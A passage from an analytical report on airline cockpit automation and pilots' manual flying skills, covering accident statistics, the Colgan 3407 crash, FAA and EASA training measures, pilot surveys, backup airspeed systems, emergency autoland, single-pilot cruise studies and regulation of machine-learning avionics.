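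| Phase of flight | Events | With a manual skill factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise or high altitude | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| Approach | 31 | 19 (61%) |
| Go-around | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Other | 10 | 3 (30%) |

Leonidov concludes that deficient manual flying skill contributes to over half of such events and that airlines need to train pilots to maintain it. But the factor includes late recognition of what the aircraft was doing and improper control inputs, as well as deficient manual flying. It would therefore cover a crew who were watching the wrong instrument, or a pilot skilled at manual flying who misunderstood a stall warning. Leonidov accepts that the effect of skill erosion on accident rates is difficult to isolate.

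The loss-of-control category is also partly circular. Airbus counts an accident as loss of control only if a system failure was not the main cause. Once accidents caused mainly by system failures are removed, pilots' actions are bound to figure in many of the rest.

The pattern by phase of flight only weakly supports the idea that pilots lose skills they do not use. If lack of practice were the main problem, the factor should be much more common at high altitude, where pilots almost never fly by hand, than on approach. The difference is six percentage points, and reclassifying one or two cases would eliminate it.

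### Colgan Air 3407

An accident report describes how a pilot flew on one day. To show that automation had eroded the pilot's skill, investigators would also need evidence that the pilot could once do the task, had practised it less because of automation, had become worse at it and would otherwise have saved the aircraft. A handling error could just as well result from a skill the pilot never learned, a situation no instructor had covered, fatigue, surprise or misleading instruments.

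The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 illustrates the difficulty. Leonidov lists it among the events that led US regulators to pay more attention to manual flying, and attributes it to incorrect manual inputs during a stall recovery. On the night of 12 February 2009, the Bombardier DHC-8-400 turboprop from Newark was approaching Buffalo with its autopilot holding altitude. The crew had reduced power and lowered the landing gear. The aircraft had no autothrottle, so its speed kept falling until the stick shaker went off and the autopilot disconnected.

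The captain should have lowered the nose and applied full power. He added some power but pulled the control column back, and the aircraft stalled. When the stick pusher activated to lower the nose, he pulled against it. The first officer retracted the flaps, which made recovery harder. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died.

In its 2010 report, the NTSB named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. Ice had built up on the aircraft but had little effect on how it flew. The stick shaker went off early, before the aircraft was close to a stall, because the crew had selected a setting for icy conditions. A correct response would have been easy, and the captain's was clearly a handling error.

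However, the captain's poor flying was probably a long-standing weakness rather than a loss of skill. He had failed several flight tests during his career, including some before he became an airline pilot. The NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, and that nobody had properly identified and corrected his weaknesses. His training had also covered how to respond to the first signs of a stall, but had not prepared him for a full stall or for the stick pusher.

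Automation may have contributed in another way. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude, as it did on Turkish Airlines 1951, and neither pilot noticed in time. A pilot flying by hand would have had to raise the nose and might have wondered why. But the NTSB also found that the pilots had been chatting about unrelated matters during a phase of flight when the rules forbid it. Such inattention can cause trouble even in an aircraft with very little automation.

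The Turkish Airlines captain is a more plausible example of lost skill, because he had apparently not practised stall recovery for 13 years. But airlines cannot let pilots rehearse stalls with passengers aboard, so the autopilot did not cause that gap in his practice.

### How large could the share be?

The available figures allow a rough estimate of how many fatal accidents involve both loss of control and poor manual flying in Leonidov's broad sense. Boeing's regional tables classify 6 of the 31 fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025 as loss of control, or 19 per cent. Airbus puts the share at 32 per cent for 2005 to 2025. If 56 per cent of these accidents had a manual skill factor, the share of all fatal accidents is between

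0.19 × 0.56 ≈ 11 per cent

and

0.32 × 0.56 ≈ 18 per cent

Skill that pilots lost through automation can account for only part of that. But the estimate leaves out handling errors in other kinds of accident, such as bad landings. It also assumes that Leonidov's percentage, which comes from a list of both incidents and accidents, applies to fatal crashes. The deaths are less evenly spread than the accidents, because loss of control so often kills everyone aboard. Those six accidents killed 428 of the 1,115 people who died aboard jets in Boeing's ten-year count.

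Similar accidents can fall into different categories. MCAS acted on a false sensor reading in both the Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 crashes. Boeing's tables place Ethiopian 302 under system failure, but they list no system failures among the fatal accidents of Asian and Pacific airlines, so Lion Air 610 must be under loss of control. There are so few fatal accidents that reclassifying one noticeably changes the percentages.

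Nobody can make a similar estimate for automation confusion, because neither manufacturer has a category for it. They sort accidents by how they ended, and confusion can lead to several outcomes. At Cali and Strasbourg, crews who had misunderstood their automation flew fully controllable aircraft into mountains, while Asiana 214 landed short of the runway.

The latest figures suggest that most handling errors now occur where pilots are least likely to have lost practice to automation. Boeing lists 36 jet accidents in 2025, ranging from collisions on the ground to the MD-11 crash. In ten of them, the aircraft's tail struck the runway on landing, and no one was hurt. Seven of those ten aircraft were short-haul types, whose pilots usually land often. Only one of the 36 descriptions mentions the autopilot. In that accident, in January, a United Airlines 787 strayed from its altitude after the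 autopilot disconnected in cruise, and one person was seriously hurt.

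## What have regulators and airlines changed, and has it worked?

Regulators acted before there was proof that automation was eroding pilots' skills. In January 2013 the FAA sent US airlines a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002), after an analysis of ordinary flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and, at quiet times, on passenger flights. EASA sent European airlines a bulletin with similar advice that April.

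Neither document was binding. The FAA's web page *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)*, updated in May 2026, describes such alerts as information and recommendations. The advice also left out cruising flight. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, and airlines have to use the autopilot to hold altitude. Pilots can therefore practise flying by hand at high altitude only in a simulator.

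The FAA's training rule of November 2013 is binding. The 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo was one of the reasons for it, according to PBS. It gave US airlines until 2019 to add several hand-flown exercises to their simulator training:

- preventing and recovering from upsets
- recovering from a full stall and from the activation of a stick pusher
- flying slowly, just above the speed at which the stall warning sounds
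- coping with unreliable airspeed readings
- flying a departure and an arrival by instruments
- recovering from a bounced landing.

Much of this list covers things that crews in earlier accidents had never learned. Colgan had not prepared its captain for a full stall or a stick pusher, and the Flight 447 copilots had never practised unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The rule is better suited to filling such gaps than to restoring skills that pilots have lost.

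It applies only to US airlines. Other countries set their own rules, which must meet minimum standards from ICAO, the UN's aviation body. For the audit *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), the US Transportation Department's inspector general asked 50 aviation authorities about their requirements, and 29 replied. Most of the 29 required training in the scenarios the FAA suggested, and 15 added others, such as aircraft failures. Twenty-two required airlines to have a policy on managing automation, which the FAA does not require.

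The same survey found that pilots' flying experience before they join an airline varies widely. Eighteen of the 29 countries let a first officer start with a licence that requires a minimum of 240 hours, while the US minimum is 750. Casner and colleagues argued that skills last longer when pilots learn them well at the start. If so, the same amount of later practice may not be enough for both groups.

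### The 2016 audit

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) had already examined whether the FAA knew how well US pilots were keeping up their skills. Auditors visited nine airlines picked at random from 81, interviewed managers, pilots and FAA inspectors, and read 19 simulator training plans.

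FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90 per cent of flight time, but said there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The FAA had not checked whether its 2013 alert had increased hand flying, and two of the nine airlines still discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to hand fly only in "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's advice, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

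None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. FAA tests did not necessarily make up for this, because many of the required exercises allowed some automation. A pilot authorised by the FAA to test others told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a mistake.

Only five of the 19 training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to judge a pilot's monitoring except by listening for callouts. Eight of the airlines covered it in their classes on crew cooperation, but the auditors thought the classes taught pilots how to share work, not how to divide their own attention. Experts had suggested more direct tests, such as checking whether a pilot notices a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path.

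The auditors recommended that the FAA define ways to measure pilots' monitoring, which airlines could use in training and testing, and set standards for deciding whether pilots got enough manual flying in training. The FAA refused to base training on such measures but promised guidance on monitoring duties by the end of January 2017. It said the 2013 rule already dealt with manual flying. The inspector general objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough, and left both recommendations open when the report came out.

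The auditors' sample of nine airlines was small, and they examined oversight without testing anyone's flying. But they were right to object that the FAA had chosen a remedy without deciding how to tell whether it worked.

### From automation policy to flight path policy

Later in 2016 the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), which advises the FAA, proposed a different approach to airline automation policies. Many airlines told pilots which level of automation to use, and some listed the levels and let crews choose. In *Recommendation 16-10*, the committee argued that such policies could make the flight path seem to be the automation's responsibility. It wanted airlines to start from the principle that every pilot must know where the aircraft is going and where it should be going, and be able to fly it there by hand.

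The committee also wanted policies to identify good opportunities for manual flying and to make clear that pilots may refuse a controller's instruction. Crews tend to accept complicated instructions by reflex, as the Cali crew did when they agreed to a new runway within seconds. Refusing a late change can prevent the rise in workload that Vanderburgh's rule about stepping down a level of automation is meant to manage.

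In May 2017 the FAA went further than it had in 2013. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007) encouraged airlines to let pilots occasionally hand-fly entire departures and arrivals, and potentially whole flights. The FAA recommended that pilots practise with different combinations of the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director, including all three off, and that the captain weigh the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience each time. It advised against blanket rules such as "never at night", and against quotas of manual flying unless scientific evidence supported them.

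The FAA's 2022 circular on flight path management, AC 120-123, brought most of this advice together and listed the manual exercises that US regulations require. It describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations, but it does not bind airlines, and the FAA will consider other ways. Its most useful new advice may be to add unexpected hand-flown exercises, because pilots know the standard ones in advance. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, autothrottle or guidance from a controller.

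| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FAA alert, 2013 | Advice | Chances to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights |
| EASA bulletin, 2013 | Advice | Manual flying in the simulator and, when appropriate, on ordinary flights |
| FAA training rule, 2013 | Compulsory from 2019 | Hand-flown simulator exercises, including stalls and upsets |
| Recommendation 16-10, 2016 | Proposal to the FAA | Airline policies centred on the flight path |
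| FAA alert, 2017 | Advice | Whole departures and arrivals by hand, at the captain's discretion |
| FAA circular, 2022 | Advice on meeting the rules | Manual flying, automation, monitoring and energy management |
| EASA bulletin, revised 2025 | Advice | Manual flying under conditions the airline has assessed |

EASA is more cautious than the FAA about pilots practising manual flying with passengers aboard. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the June revision of its bulletin, referred airlines to the FAA's circular but noted that the FAA "suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight during normal operations". EASA wanted airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise, write the conditions into their manuals, and use recorded flight data to check whether hand flying made flights less precise. It did not think the problem serious enough for a binding safety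 directive.

International standards have moved slowly. The United States presented its draft circular to ICAO's assembly in the paper *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*, and the FAA was leading an ICAO working group on pilots' reliance on automation. In 2022 the group expected to finish its research the following March, but the inspector general found no clear date for the standards meant to follow. The FAA lists its circular as active, but the advice on hand flying with passengers aboard remains voluntary in the United States and Europe.

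### What airlines allow

Airlines have used this freedom in very different ways. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Some described policies of keeping the autopilot on from shortly after take-off until just before landing. One said the autopilot at their airline was always on from a height of 200 feet after take-off until 500 feet before landing. Other pilots had to fly a raw data approach at least once a month.

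The table shows the main regional differences. The first column gives the share of pilots whose airline allowed and supported manual flying without limits. The other two columns count the pilots who chose each description of their airline's policy. Pilots could choose more than one.

| Region | No limits on manual flying | Encouraged when conditions allow | Autopilot on early, off late |
|---|---|---|---|
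| Europe | 57% | 894 | 158 |
| North America | 55% | 127 | 20 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 38% | 291 | 157 |
| Africa | 38% | 77 | 38 |
| North Asia | 31% | 44 | 25 |
| Asia Pacific | 29% | 485 | 191 |
| Former Soviet states | 25% | 27 | 13 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 13% | 417 | 638 |

The survey is better for comparing regions than for describing pilots worldwide. Only 4 per cent of respondents worked in North America, while 26 per cent worked in the Middle East and North Africa. Many pilots from one large airline may have reported the same policy. Pilots who care about manual flying were probably also more likely to fill in a 42-question survey about it.

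Many policies fall between the extremes, allowing hand flying below 10,000 feet as long as the autothrottle and flight director stay on. These policies give pilots little chance to practise managing speed, the part of hand flying that Casner's pilots struggled with most. Of the pilots who answered IATA's question about approaches, 53 per cent said they flew none with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off.

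### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

When IATA asked pilots what would stop them from flying by hand, they most often mentioned bad weather and poor visibility, followed by traffic and fatigue. These are sensible reasons, and the FAA lists similar ones, but at a busy airport they can rule out hand flying for most of the working day.

Modern routes also give pilots fewer chances to practice hand flying. By the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on automated navigation. Seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased the number of satellite-guided arrivals between 2010 and 2013. Airlines and controllers want these routes because they save fuel and fit more aircraft into the same airspace, so opportunities for hand flying are likely to keep shrinking.

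Fear of blame discourages pilots from flying by hand, and airlines could remove this obstacle themselves. Most large airlines collect data from their flights and use software to flag any that exceed set limits on speed, height or descent rate. A pilot flying by hand is more likely to trigger a flag, and some of IATA's respondents said their managers punished pilots for doing so. Pilots described warning letters and even dismissals. One thought flight-data monitoring was probably the main reason many pilots no longer flew by hand, and described their attitude as "Better to stay out of trouble and under the radar".

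A written policy can encourage manual flying while the airline's disciplinary practice prevents it. Of the 3,452 pilots who answered a survey, 37 per cent had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot, though many gave reasons other than blame. When asked to rank the causes of declining skill, 1,129 pilots put airline policies first, compared with 762 who chose lack of practice. IATA recommended that airlines keep monitoring manual flying, but without punishing pilots. The monitoring data are the best way for an airline to find out whether its pilots are improving.

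Long-haul pilots make too few flights for any change in automation policy to solve their lack of hand-flying practice. If pilots hand-flew for ten minutes after each take-off and ten minutes before each landing, a short-haul pilot with 17 flights a month at the controls would get 5 hours and 40 minutes of practice, while a long-haul pilot with three would get one hour. *Flying the Needles* therefore suggests rostering pilots on both kinds of flight, or moving them between long-haul and short-haul more often. The FAA has asked airlines to give every member of a long-haul crew regular time at the controls, but it has not said how much.

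Simulator training has to make up the difference, but it includes little manual flying. In IATA's survey, 60 per cent of pilots said manual flying took up less than a fifth of their recurrent training, and those who gave a time usually said about half an hour a session. Only 18 per cent said their manual training included the cruise. Legally required exercises for engine failures and other emergencies fill most of the schedule.

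### Does practice or training help?

The evidence is best for hand-eye skills, where Haslbeck and colleagues linked accuracy to recent practice and the Delft students relearned quickly. But none of this work tested a policy. A proper trial would assign some pilots to fly more approaches by hand for several months, have a similar group keep its usual routine, and test both before and after. Neither the FAA's two alerts nor EASA's bulletin cites such a trial.

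Gillen's results for 30 pilots suggest that pilots need to practise the specific skill they want to keep. The Office of Inspector General noted that 80 per cent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, which is more hand flying than many airlines now allow. Yet the group averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on manoeuvres flown with only basic instruments, on a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. Some may have exaggerated how much they practised, or they may have practised mainly with the flight director on, which would explain why they fell below standard without it.

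The main doubt about training for stalls and other emergencies is whether pilots can apply it outside the exercise. In a 2013 NASA study that the inspector general summarised, airline pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form used in training and in less predictable forms closer to a real flight. The researchers found that pilots' training might not carry over well to real flights. This agrees with Casner's later experiment, in which pilots whose airlines had trained them on puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. The NASA finding also supports the FAA's advice to surprise pilots in the simulator, although that advice is voluntary and the compulsory exercises can still be predictable.

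The accident record also cannot show whether upset training works. Loss-of-control accidents have become rarer, but airlines were also replacing older aircraft with ones that have flight envelope protection, and the US rule took full effect only in 2019. Fatal loss-of-control accidents are so rare that even a very effective course would take many years to noticeably change their number. The training also depends on how accurately simulators reproduce an aircraft's behavior near and beyond the stall. The FAA checks simulator quality through its National Simulator Program. In a September report, GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, described the program as vital to pilot training.

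The evidence on monitoring is also limited. Callouts helped in trials, but a callout shows only that a pilot noticed one change at one moment. The FAA now publishes guidance on monitoring duties, and ACT ARC has recommended lessons for pilots and instructors. Without the measures the inspector general asked for, an airline can show that its pilots attended the lessons, but it can't show that they notice more as a result.

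Some of the evidence is opinion. When IATA asked whether simulator training could compensate for a lack of hand flying on ordinary flights, 1,632 pilots disagreed and 1,161 agreed. Pilots have experience of both, but their answers do not measure how well they fly. Pilots are not reliable judges of their own skill either. In the same survey, 68 per cent rated their manual flying as good or very good, but IATA reported that airlines' simulator grades were lower.

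The FAA has tried to find out how airlines responded to its 2017 alert. Its *SAFO Survey for Training*, which MITRE was to distribute, asks airline training staff which changes they made after the alert, how long these took, and what data they used to judge the effect. The answers could show how widely airlines had followed the alert, but unless airlines had measured pilots' performance before and after the changes, they could not show whether pilots flew better.

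Many airlines may not have done so. Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy, presented a survey of 23 airlines at an industry conference in 2025, with Kathy Abbott of the FAA as collaborator. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of respondents, who included heads of training and chief pilots, admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. Every European airline surveyed said it knew, but Advani doubted some of the answers because the safety department, rather than the people who planned the training, often watched the data.

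Advani also described flight data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30 per cent of pilots began using a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Not all of these flights ended in bad landings, so the habit could have gone unnoticed. One airline's figures from one period cannot show a decline, so the word "crisis" in the article's title goes too far. But recorded data can reveal a specific bad habit, which an airline could train its pilots to correct before counting again a year later.

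### The case against hand flying with passengers aboard

Some pilots and managers think the drawbacks of the practice outweigh its benefits. A pilot flying by hand has less attention for everything else, and the pilot monitoring has to take over tasks such as setting the heading and altitude on the panel. In IATA's survey, 82 per cent said manual flying affected how the crew worked together, and many of their comments were about the extra workload. Passengers also have not agreed to take part in pilots' training. The crew of the Airbus that struck its tail at East Midlands had chosen to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather.

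The argument is partly about numbers. Practice makes flying safer overall only if

r < f × d

where r is the accident risk that practice adds to an average flight, f is how often crews face a difficult takeover, and d is how much practice lowers their chance of failing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one flight in a million involves such a takeover, and that practice cuts the failure rate from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The most risk that practice could add without doing net harm is then

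1/1,000,000 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million flights

With about 35 million flights a year worldwide, that is roughly one extra accident every three years. Airlines would struggle to detect a risk that small, so they cannot assume that practice is harmless.

But the formula leaves out a large benefit. Pilots fly nearly every landing by hand, so practice that improves their control of speed and attitude should make those landings safer too. The risk also depends heavily on when pilots practise. On a clear day with little traffic, a rested crew can hand-fly an approach and switch the autopilot back on if the workload rises. The FAA's list of conditions is meant to keep practice to flights like these. IATA's respondents generally blamed their unstable approaches on poor planning, late instructions from controllers or a failure to monitor the automation rather than on manual flying, although pilots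 who like flying by hand may be inclined to excuse it.

Opponents can reply that simulators offer the practice without the risk. Advani considers them excellent for learning basic skills but too forgiving, because they leave out real weather, busy traffic, fatigue and the surprise of unexpected events. Confidence may matter as much as accuracy, because a pilot who has only flown by hand in a simulator may hesitate to disconnect an autopilot that is doing something wrong.

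Pilots can still practise stalls, failed instruments and high-altitude flying safely only in simulators, and most of the accidents in which crews lost control after suddenly having to take over from the automation involved at least one of these. Hand flying with passengers aboard is better suited to practising visual approaches and speed control, which the Asiana trainee struggled with.

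## Would more capable automation remove the problem?

Training and hand flying are meant to make pilots better at taking over from the automation. The opposite remedy is to make the automation capable enough that they seldom or never have to.

More capable automation could reduce accidents by making pilots take over less often. Of the 30 crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise, one lost control. If automation made such takeovers more than 30 times rarer, there would be fewer accidents even if every remaining crew lost control. Fully automating a function can also remove confusion. On modern jets, computers control each engine's fuel flow and power more consistently than a person could. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told The Air Current that automating every task within a function is generally safer because it leaves fewer chances for miscommunication between pilots and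 machines.

The counterargument is that each improvement makes takeovers rarer but harder. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum" in a 2017 paper that Strauch quotes in the tribute to Bainbridge. Engineers fix the failures they can foresee, so pilots increasingly face the ones nobody foresaw. A large enough fall in takeovers would still outweigh the added difficulty, but this comparison leaves out accidents that new automation itself causes, as MCAS did.

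### Airspeed without the probes

Backup airspeed is a direct answer to the failure on Air France 447. A computer that knows a wing's lift and angle of attack can work out the speed:

V ≈ √(2nW ÷ ρ₀SC)

W is the aircraft's weight, n is the load factor (lift divided by weight), S is the wing area, and C is the lift coefficient for the measured angle of attack. With ρ₀, the density of air at sea level, the formula gives roughly the speed that the airspeed indicator should show. The calculation needs no pitot probe, but it needs corrections at high speed. Because of the square root, an error of 10 per cent in C changes the answer by only about 5 per cent, or 14 knots at 272 knots. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* gives the accuracy of the Airbus version as ±15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit as a reminder of this limit.

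Airbus had an earlier backup in 2006, a scale with red and green bands whose logic was "fly the green", as one of its staff told FlightGlobal. Crews could use it only below 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped at Flight 447's cruising altitude. The new version works at any altitude, and the engines can also supply an airspeed reading, according to Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025). More importantly, it lets the automation keep working:

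| Speed data left | What the automation can still do |
|---|---|
| One normal source | Autopilot, flight director and autothrottle stay on, but cannot land automatically |
| Backup speed only | All three stay on, but follow only targets the pilots select |
| None | They hold level flight and heading at a moderate speed, with the flaps up |

With this equipment, ice in the probes should no longer force the crew to take over suddenly. Even in the worst case, they would probably not have to fly by hand until they extended the flaps to land. They would then be close to the ground with very little information, which fits the warning about harder takeovers. But they would have had time to prepare, and lack of time was one of Bainbridge's main concerns.

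Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that the company's changes have cut autopilot losses after system failures by 70 per cent. If takeovers after airspeed failures fell by that much, crews would have to fail more than three times as often (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3) before accidents increased. That would mean failing in about one takeover in nine, up from one in 30. However, the 70 per cent is the manufacturer's own figure, and it also covers FMS and landing gear system failures.

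Most of the older fleet does not have the full set of changes yet:

| Share of fleet equipped | A320 family | A330 | A380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot that survives more failures | 52% | 25% | 91% |
| Backup speed at any altitude | 31% | 11% | In development |
| Limit on nose-up pitch in alternate law | 20% | 0% | In development |

The pitch limit addresses what Flight 447's pilot did after taking over. It delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back, but a stall is still possible. Installation is furthest behind on the A330, the type that crashed, although Airbus supplies the software free and expects it to take under five hours to install. Some aircraft lack the computers to run it. The software is needed because the backup speed function activates more than once a day across the fleet.

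A backup airspeed calculation does not help much if the autopilot disconnects anyway. The Boeing 787 also calculates airspeed from the angle of attack, but when that figure differed greatly from the probes' reading, the autopilot disconnected, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety agency. In 2015 ice disturbed a 787's airspeed readings for about 17 seconds. The flight controls dropped into a mode with fewer protections and could not return to normal, so the crew had to fly by hand for the rest of the flight, which diverted to Darwin and landed safely. Boeing then revised the software so that the aircraft was less likely to respond this way to a brief disturbance, the ATSB reported.

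### Landing without a pilot

Some small aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency. In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with its pilots unresponsive before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. According to The Air Current, that accident inspired Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin.

A pilot or passenger can start Emergency Autoland with a button. It can also start by itself if it detects erratic flying, or after an automatic emergency descent, when the pilot does not respond to a check (FAA, *Emergency Autoland Overview*). The system chooses an airport using runway size, wind and other data, and announces its plans by radio. It then lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and it has since become nearly standard on owner-flown turbine aircraft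 (AIN, *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market*, 2026). By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, but there had been only one recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026).

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically. The aircraft broadcast that its pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious, and landed safely near Denver. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots' company said they left the system on because of cloud, icing, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and because the system was "all-or-nothing".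 They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

Regulators had certified Autoland on the assumption that nobody aboard could fly. Without a pilot, the chance of surviving is very low, so they accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require of an airliner's automatic landing system. Suppose, with invented figures, that Autoland crashed once in 1,000 landings and two healthy pilots crashed once in 100,000. Autoland would greatly improve the odds for a passenger beside an unconscious pilot, but healthy pilots who used it would be 100 times more likely to crash. The King Air's crew faced much worse conditions than usual, so their choice may have been right.

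The pilots, however, were supervising a system that Garmin had not designed for supervision. They could not change radio frequency without cancelling it. The flight manual did not mention that the system cannot go around, which a pilot watching the approach would want to know. According to The Air Current, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. Garmin is now reconsidering some of its assumptions.

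### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers want to use automation to reduce the number of pilots a long flight needs. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest. Under the manufacturers' proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other slept. They argue that existing automation, with better systems, procedures and training, could make this as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. Pilots already do something similar for shorter periods under European guidance, which lets one nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up properly.

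EASA managed a study of the idea as part of an EU research programme. Dutch and German aerospace researchers compared how one pilot and two would handle the tasks and emergencies of a flight. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The A320 experiment covered fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the A350 experiment covered normal flight and failures. The researchers tested a concept in which the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

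In the A320 experiment, the pilots who were alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. They also reported being bored throughout, and 80 per cent of crews reported high levels of fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Bainbridge's warning about monitoring matters more here because there is no second pilot to notice a lapse in attention.

In the A350 experiment, a complex failure could create a high workload, though this varied a lot between crews. Pilots needed a working autopilot to complete all the recovery actions alone. One pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. Almost all the participants worried about having nobody to check their work. Rutten and colleagues thought software could check some predictable tasks, but found no general replacement for a second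 pilot's cross-checks.

A sleeping pilot would also be slow to take over. Earlier research suggests that people may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The A320 experiment found no such effect, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But it had few participants, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Flight 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.

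The pilot at the controls might also fall ill. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice a pilot's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and doubted that pilots would accept intrusive sensors. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Toilet breaks would also be a problem, because healthy pilots average a little over two hours between them and a pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in.

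The study concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the arrangement would be as safe as normal operations, which is different from showing that it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA used current cockpits as its reference and wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further.

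Pilots' unions welcomed the result. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told ICAO that automation should support two pilots and cannot make up for a missing one. It doubted that the risks could ever be made tolerable, a stronger claim than the study made. A pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* was more careful, calling the study "not a final verdict". Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the problems with sleep and cross-checking exist whatever their motives. Airbus is likely to continue its research, according to AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025).

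### Machine learning in the cockpit

Most of the systems described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning derives its rules from examples, which suits tasks such as recognising a runway in a camera image. FLYER notes that Airbus has flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots kept their hands just above the controls. Those trials, which ended in 2020, used image recognition.

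Learned systems are hard to regulate because engineers cannot check them line by line against a written specification. EASA's 2024 guidance sorts these systems by how much authority they leave to people. At the first level, the system assists a pilot, who makes the decisions. At the second, it works with the pilot and can carry out some actions under supervision. The guidance did not cover the third level, advanced automation. For the first two, EASA wants developers to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, monitor whether it is still within them, and give pilots explanations that are clear and timely enough to act on. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for these levels.

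The FAA's 2024 roadmap also favours introducing AI gradually, starting where a failure would do little harm. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, because test results for the second kind may not stay valid. It warns against describing AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan and does not set rules for airlines.

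Both approaches keep a human responsible, so they also keep the supervisor's problem. Endsley argued in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that as a system becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand the system and to know when it will fail. EASA's demand for explanations is meant to help, but an explanation takes time to read and judge. The crew of Turkish Airlines 1951 had 24 seconds between the speed falling below its target and the stick shaker activating. Explanations are more likely to help with planning a diversion than with a sudden upset.

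### Which of Bainbridge's ironies can technology answer?

Better technology has already addressed some of these problems. Strauch credits terrain, weather and collision warnings with helping to make flying safer. Backup airspeed gives pilots time before they have to act. The roll alerts on newer 737s address the problem of automation hiding a growing fault.

Strauch thought the central irony would last as long as designers could not guarantee a system free of unexpected faults, because the public would want a person there to deal with them. Alarms are only a partial answer, since several can sound at once, as they did on Flight 447. Strauch also pointed to a mistake that crews kept repeating. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway because the pilots had relied on a malfunctioning autothrottle. The crews of Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214 later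 made the same mistake, each in a more advanced aircraft than the one before.

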